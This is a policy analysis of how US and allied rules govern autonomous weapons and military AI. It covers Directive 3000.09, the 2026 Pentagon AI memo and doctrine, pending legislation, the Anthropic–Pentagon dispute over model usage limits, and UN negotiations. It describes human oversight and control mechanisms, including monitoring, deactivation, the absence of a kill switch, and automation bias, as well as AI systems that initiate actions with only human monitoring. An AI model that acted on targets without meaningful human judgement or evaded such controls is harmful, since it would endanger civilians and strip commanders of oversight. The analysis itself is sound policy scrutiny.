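The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The US government called it a flexible term in an August 2018 paper, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so nobody has to steer it by hand or approve each shot.

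The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. It sets out how a weapon that attacks without further human action can win approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy in 2023, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Even officials get this wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that he was mistaken. In 2026 the Pentagon came close to repeating the mistake in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which cited the directive as maintaining that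 "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Much of the directive concerns engineering. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. A drone hunting launchers in one valley would have to break off if it could not stay inside the valley and jamming blocked the request. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch it off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the system's data sources. Lawyers review each weapon, and testers check it again when the software changes.

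The directive's aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to rule them out entirely. It contains no figure for what is acceptable.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

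Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The rules apply to the earlier examples roughly as follows.

| System | Category in the directive | Senior review |
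|---|---|---|
| A drone that a pilot has locked onto one warehouse | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles while the crew supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No, because of an exemption for such defences |
| Drones sent to find and attack any launcher in a valley | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Separate software that ranks radar sites for an officer | Not a weapon system | No, the directive doesn't apply |

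A weapon still needs the review if it also has a mode that puts a person in charge, so a manufacturer can't avoid the review by adding one. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Developers of Ukrainian-style drones keep retraining the software, so how often those drones would need a new review would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial change.

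The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require the Pentagon to explain any changes in the directive to the defence committees within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public can read the review criteria but cannot find out which weapons have met them. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the revised directive as evidence that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

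### The software outside the directive

The table's last row matters most for the cases in Gaza and Iran. Decision-support software is normally not a weapon system, so the directive's tests and approvals don't apply to it. The Maven Smart System helped put a school on the target list for the first day of the war, and on that reading no under secretary had to certify beforehand that staff using it could exercise appropriate judgement. The US military could also buy something like Lavender without this review, although a small drone that autonomously attacked one parked truck would need two rounds of approval.

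A strike suggested by such software must still comply with IHL and the rules of engagement, like any other strike. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how the AI works and can audit its data sources. That would have been useful in Minab, but a principle is easier to neglect than a requirement for three senior officials to sign off.

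The boundary is also less clear than it appears in the table. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets. Maven does similar work, but as a separate program. If the same code were built into a missile launcher, the directive's testing rules would cover it.

### Did the January memo drop human judgement?

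On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's second name for the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch later charged in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement.

The memo's public text doesn't support this. Hegseth never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgement in its six pages, and he doesn't repeal any rule on autonomous weapons. The directive was evidently still in force in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it. The memo also has a classified annex, which could contain something more.

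Human Rights Watch had better grounds for its wider worry. Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification policies that slow the fielding of AI among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and ordered officials to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

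Directive 3000.09 is mostly a Pentagon rule and not a statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it. No public evidence shows that it has. It is also unclear whether Congress would hear about such a waiver, because the duty to notify covers waivers issued under the directive, and the board's authority comes from the memo.

The memo also requires the newest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. That may be sensible for a program that summarises reports, since an old model can make mistakes that a new one avoids. The deadline is much harder to reconcile with the directive if the model helps a weapon choose targets, because 30 days leaves little time for realistic testing, a legal review and three signatures. The memo does not set separate update schedules for office software and weapons, which would be the obvious solution. For targeting software outside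 the directive, the 30-day goal is currently the more specific instruction.

### AI that "initiates actions"

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which is unclassified but hasn't been published. The newest edition the public can read is from 2018, and there was another update in September 2024. Bloomberg reporters read the April edition, and outsiders know its contents from their June story, which NDTV carried.

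A new chapter on the future describes a move from human-in-the-loop systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. The reason given is that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which could take people out of the loop.

The same document warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Staff must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. The new edition also has more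 on reducing civilian harm, though it isn't known whether this is a response to the strike on Minab.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

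These statements don't strictly contradict the doctrine, and it would be unfair to call them false on this evidence, because the officials were describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. But they are not a promise about the next war, and someone still has to decide which decisions count as "critical". Stanley's assurance also depends on what the agents do before a person sees the result, the stage at which Davidovic thinks human judgement disappears.

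"Initiates actions" could also mean many things. A person who monitors the software and occasionally intervenes is more than enough if it sends a satellite to take another picture of the radar on the hill. But if it launches a missile at the radar by mistake, she has to notice and stop the missile before it arrives. At 1,000 actions a day, she would have about 86 seconds for each, even if she worked around the clock. A useful doctrine would name the actions that software may start by itself, and Bloomberg's account doesn't mention such a list.

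### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. By early December there was no public sign of an update, so the 2023 text remains the latest publicly available version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive and kept the new version private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it has changed the directive, it should have told the defence committees within 30 days.

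Trump's memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would have to contain. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to respect the chain of command. Commanders stay accountable for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, which a human on the loop could do. The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear. The Pentagon could keep the old phrase and still comply, but nothing in the public text requires it to.

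An annual review makes sense because the 2012 directive stood for about a decade before its revision, and the 2023 version predates the use of language models in targeting. The danger is that officials will use the review mainly to remove delays. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order about the risks a rapid update would pose to US troops and their allies. He asked what would reduce those risks if the new rules cut testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His objections were military as much as humanitarian. According to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), his questions included how the directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether enemies might provoke accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would close their bases and airspace to US forces.

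### What Congress may put into law

Congress could make the requirement harder to remove. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process, and say more about what the phrase demands:

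- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- Those in control must receive enough data to monitor the system.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Democrats drafted most of this text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee still largely supports autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

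The bill would appeal to anyone worried about the January memo mainly because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statute. The records would also help investigators see why software selected one target over another. Manual control is harder to guarantee when an enemy jams the link, so Congress or the Pentagon would have to decide whether an automatic abort is enough.

The rule would also depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With too few testers, a strict rule may lead to either long delays or quick approvals. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, a Defense Daily story from November 2026 or earlier, described negotiations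 on a final bill as still under way.

### Updating the definitions

Some critics would keep most of the directive but change its definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a critical lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but that the Pentagon's definitions need only an update.

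There are good reasons to keep the present definition. It doesn't depend on how advanced a weapon's software is, so it won't become obsolete with the next model. Manufacturers, testers and lawyers have worked with these categories since 2012, and a completely new set would lead to several years of new arguments about where each weapon belongs.

The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator retains control over that decision. Suppose software finds eighty sites, ranks them and sends a drone to each one that an officer approves. She has formally selected every target, even if she spent ten seconds on each, so the drone needs no senior review. An update could say that an operator selects a target only if she has the time and evidence to reject it. Officials would then have to examine the officer's working conditions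 as well as the drone.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal fits the evidence from Gaza and Minab, where the serious mistakes came before anyone fired a weapon. Testers would have to examine such software under realistic conditions, ideally with out-of-date records among the data, and staff would have to be able to audit its sources.

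On its own, the proposal would achieve less than it seems to. Software that only recommends targets for a person to select would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review. Maven would undergo more testing, but the three officials would still not have to approve it. A broad definition might also cover ordinary maps and databases and overload reviewers with paperwork. A more practical rule would cover software that identifies, ranks or recommends targets, and would require senior approval when those targets are people or sites near civilians.

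### A command for autonomous warfare

While the Pentagon revises its rules, it is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, the command would have a four-star commander and would build and supply drones and robots for the whole military, which currently has 11 combatant commands.

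Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. According to National Law Review's more detailed account, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation.

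The command could help with human judgement by training operators to a common standard and collecting reports of failures from all the services, so that each could learn from the others' mistakes. The present directive requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons only in ways that officials have approved, and this rule would also apply to the new commander.

However, the incentives favour speed and numbers. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and on a large scale, and it does not mention human judgement. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems they expand. Combat performance is a good measure if someone checks what each drone hit, because counting only explosions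 would credit a drone for hitting tractors it mistook for launchers.

The Senate's bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. That could make testing faster and more realistic, but a commander whose job is to field thousands of drones shouldn't be the only one to decide whether they are ready. The Pentagon's independent test office would still be needed, preferably with most of its budget.

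### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover military AI in general, including decision-support software, which the American directive does not cover. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess the ethical risks of each project and seek higher-level approval for riskier projects. The rules apply from a system's design to its retirement. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons.

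Since 2022, British policy has required weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have human involvement suited to the context, a standard about as flexible as the American phrase. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no operational definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to tell which systems the policy covers. The policy may also be changing. A single line in *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru, attributes to the Financial Times a report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. It is unclear from that line whether this means software that suggests targets to an officer, which British policy already permits, or weapons that attack without an officer's approval.

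NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. They closely resemble the Pentagon's five. A review board created in 2022 helps turn them into practical standards. These matter for NATO's own headquarters, which bought a version of Maven in 2025, but the alliance can't forbid a member to field a weapon. If a British aircraft carries out a strike based on an American target file, each country applies its own rules to its part, and someone has to make sure that neither assumes the other has checked the target.

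China's public position sounds strict but would restrict little. In a 2021 position paper it called for human control over military AI. In a 2022 paper for UN talks it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate with no human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, as the wording suggests, the ban would cover hardly any real weapon. Even the Ukrainian drones sent to destroy everything near Bakhmut might fall outside the ban, since nothing suggests that they learned new behaviour.

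China has published no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell who approves an autonomous weapon there or how it is tested. In his June memorandum, Trump accused America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He may be right about China, but the memorandum contains no evidence, and the lack of published rules doesn't prove that China neglects oversight.

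| Rules | Who approves | What is tested | What is public | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, twice, unless exempt or waived | Reliability, limits on time and area, controls, resistance to an enemy | The 2023 directive, but not individual reviews | Pentagon leaders, and Congress through laws and budgets |
| US, decision-support software | No one under the directive | Depends on the programme and general AI policy | General principles, but not the current targeting doctrine | Pentagon leaders and Congress |
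| Britain | Higher levels for riskier projects | Safety, reliability and ethical risk, plus the legality of weapons | JSP 936, but few individual assessments | The ministry, with Parliament questioning ministers |
| NATO | NATO bodies for shared systems, governments for their own | Standards based on the six principles | The principles | Member governments |
| China | Not public | Not public | Diplomatic papers | The Communist Party's military leadership |

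All these rules rely mainly on armed forces and ministries to police themselves. Publishing the rules makes it a little easier for outsiders to check that they do. Anyone can read the six-page January memo to test Human Rights Watch's claim about it, and Gallego could name the protections he feared losing because they were in a public directive. Outsiders can't check China's procedures or the American doctrine of April 2026 in this way.

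## Should companies that supply AI set limits on its military use?

Armed forces mostly regulate their own use of AI, but a supplier can also refuse to provide it for certain purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, would not let the Pentagon use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government cut ties with the company in February 2026, and the two sides have been in court since March.

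### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger while they were in force, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time after 18 months of vetting.

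That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI memo then required a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

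The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. So the two sides were arguing mainly about who would decide on such uses in future.

An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later cited the question as a further reason to distrust the company, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he did not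 object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

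At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude reportedly still in use inside the Maven Smart System.

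OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If officials followed Hegseth's memo, the agreement includes the "any lawful use" clause. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's Congressional Research Service brief, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude.

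### Two laws, two results

Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. One law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and concluded that the government had punished it for criticising official policy.

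The procedure was also weak. The official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, although Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

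The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the majority's reading could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

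The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who points out that the Pentagon kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety, and acted only when the contract talks failed. This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not of why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll. That ban, however, was not before the D.C. Circuit.

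Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, there was no public sign of a decision or a settlement.

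For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use Anthropic's products. At the start of December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams across the American public sector through a government cloud service.

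### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can limit how a customer uses its model in four main ways. The right-hand column is based on evidence about Claude that Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government did not rebut that evidence.

| Method | What it can do | What happens on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid a use and give grounds for ending the contract | The supplier can't see users' requests, so it learns of a breach only if someone reports it |
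| Model training | Make the model refuse some requests | The refusals remain, but the supplier can't see them or alter the model |
| Access controls | Determine who receives the model | The supplier can withhold the next model but can't shut down the one it delivered |
| Monitoring | Flag harmful requests, and sometimes block them | The software records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and it can't block anything |

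*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the appeals court it has no "kill switch". Lin called the military usage policy a purely contractual limit, whereas Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. They were partly describing different moments, because Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon already has but could train the next one to refuse more.

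The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, so they have a chance to find such refusals, but they could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped resolve the problem, but a targeting staff in the middle of an operation couldn't wait for a fix.

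Training is also a poor way to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Suppose a program uses a model to rank ten vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. The ranking might go to an officer for review or to a drone that will attack the top-ranked vehicle. The request could be identical in both cases, so training the model to refuse it would also deny the officer the ranking, and training the model to answer it would allow the drone's attack. Only someone who can inspect the whole system can tell the two cases apart, and on a classified network that person works for the government or one of its cleared contractors.

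### Veto or warning?

The main argument against suppliers' limits is that they are undemocratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse him money, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If each of the Pentagon's AI suppliers wrote its own list of forbidden uses, executives' moral views would shape how the country fights. Another company might also set limits for worse reasons than Anthropic's, such as pleasing a foreign customer.

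There is also a military argument against these limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on, because commanders can't be sure it will work. Katsas likewise thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". Calling a supplier for permission would be useless with a missile thirty seconds away, yet Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

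This is a good reason to reject exceptions by telephone, but a weaker one against a fixed limit that everyone knows beforehand. A commander who knows that a model isn't available for missile defence can use other software. The danger comes from unexpected limits and from relying so heavily on one supplier that no alternative is ready.

One argument for company limits is that the maker may know best where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, not from second-guessing military operations. A company may also decline to sell. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. Seventeen former security officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, fear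 that companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

The argument from expertise supports Anthropic's limit on weapons but not its limit on domestic surveillance. Engineers can measure how often Claude misidentifies a vehicle, but they have no special authority on how far the state may watch its citizens. Even on weapons, the company has only part of the relevant knowledge, because the Pentagon knows its missions and holds classified results that the company never sees. A limit based on reliability should also change as models improve, which requires both sides to share test results.

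A written warning would often do more good than a ban. An aircraft manufacturer states the maximum load, so an air force that exceeds it in an emergency knows the risk and can hold someone responsible. An AI supplier could similarly list the tasks on which its model is unreliable, and the Pentagon could require a named officer to sign before anyone used the model for them. If the company finds a use unacceptable however well the model works, it can refuse to sell, preferably before the military depends on the product.

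### The strikes these limits allow

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. People approved the target, so the weapon was not fully autonomous, and the software supported their decision, which the company allowed. The ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, so it would not obviously rule out a system like Lavender, which scored almost everyone in Gaza. Villar's criticism that a person can keep control of a strike without exercising judgement therefore applies to the contract as well as to the officer.

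Anthropic's reasoning supports going further than the limits it has set. If Claude makes too many mistakes to attack targets by itself, its safety as an adviser depends on people catching those mistakes. Anthropic therefore has good reason to care whether a reviewer has 20 seconds or half an hour to check Claude's advice, and whether she has any evidence besides the model's summary.

In the company's defence, it could hardly enforce a rule about review times when it can't see the requests. Palantir is better placed because it can build checks into Maven. Palantir's changes after Minab show that suppliers can improve decision support without forbidding anything, although the Pentagon has to want the feature and leave it switched on.

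### What a law could settle

A contract binds only those who sign it. When Anthropic kept its two limits, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A law could bind every supplier and the Pentagon's own programmers, and it would stay in force until legislators changed it. It would also change what "all lawful uses" means without anyone renegotiating a contract. The phrase can now include autonomous weapons, because Pentagon policy permits them after a review and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy itself.

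The Senate committee's defence bill, which Liang described, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. By early December, there was no sign that any of these provisions had become law.

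The November elections may change what Congress can do. Democrats won both chambers, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Adam Smith and Jack Reed to lead the two armed services committees from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so the most promising route is still the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject.

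A rule on human judgement wouldn't cover how agencies may use AI to combine data about Americans, so Congress would need separate rules for that. It also wouldn't settle whether a restriction that a company states openly counts as manipulation under the supply-chain law. Congress could amend the law to say that it doesn't, which would still leave the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own words already show that it meant the law for other threats.

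However, no statute can list the vehicles that the next version of a model will confuse. Even a good law would have to require suppliers to report such faults and assign someone with a security clearance to check whether the forces act on the reports.

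## Can states agree on common rules for human control?

Even a strict American law would not bind Russia, China or Israel. For more than a decade, governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many states want to add one on autonomous weapons.

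The convention has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The rule helps keep the major military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them, but it also lets the least willing members decide how fast the talks move. In 2021 the members could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called it "a complete failure".

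In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts the more definite task of agreeing on the "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group had to write down what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft through 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

### The December draft as a specification

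The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), in its version of 18 December 2025, reads in places like an engineering specification. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target's parameters. It would therefore cover drones sent to find launchers in a valley.

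The draft prohibits any use of such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to which these measures contribute:

- Command: The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits: Commanders restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
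- Mission: The system can't "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, even by learning as it goes.
- Deactivation: People can switch the weapon off in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- Testing: States test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and review later changes that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets.
- Automation bias: States prevent and reduce it "as much as possible", and give people training and displays they can understand.

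Engineers could build the limits on area, duration and number of attacks into a drone, but the draft gives no figures, so twenty minutes and twenty days would both count as limits on duration. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a weapon guarding an empty stretch of sea can safely wait longer than one flying over villages. But a state could set very loose limits and still say it had complied.

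The "and/or" is useful when an enemy jams the link, because a drone could still disable itself after its 20 minutes. It also means a weapon could meet the requirement even if nobody could ever call it off.

"Significantly" is another vague word. Armies might disagree about whether the unauthorised detour in Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story is a significant change. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January consultation were concerned about the word. Some also objected that the draft recommends legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them.

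The clause on automation bias is the hardest to test. The draft does not specify a method for reducing this bias, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that some methods work much better than others. A state could at least check whether its method works by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

### What changed by September

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of the last session left. On the final evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group's report is therefore dated 4 September, although the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

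Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting a week later, records governments' views of the adopted text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
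| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system itself | Missing, according to France |
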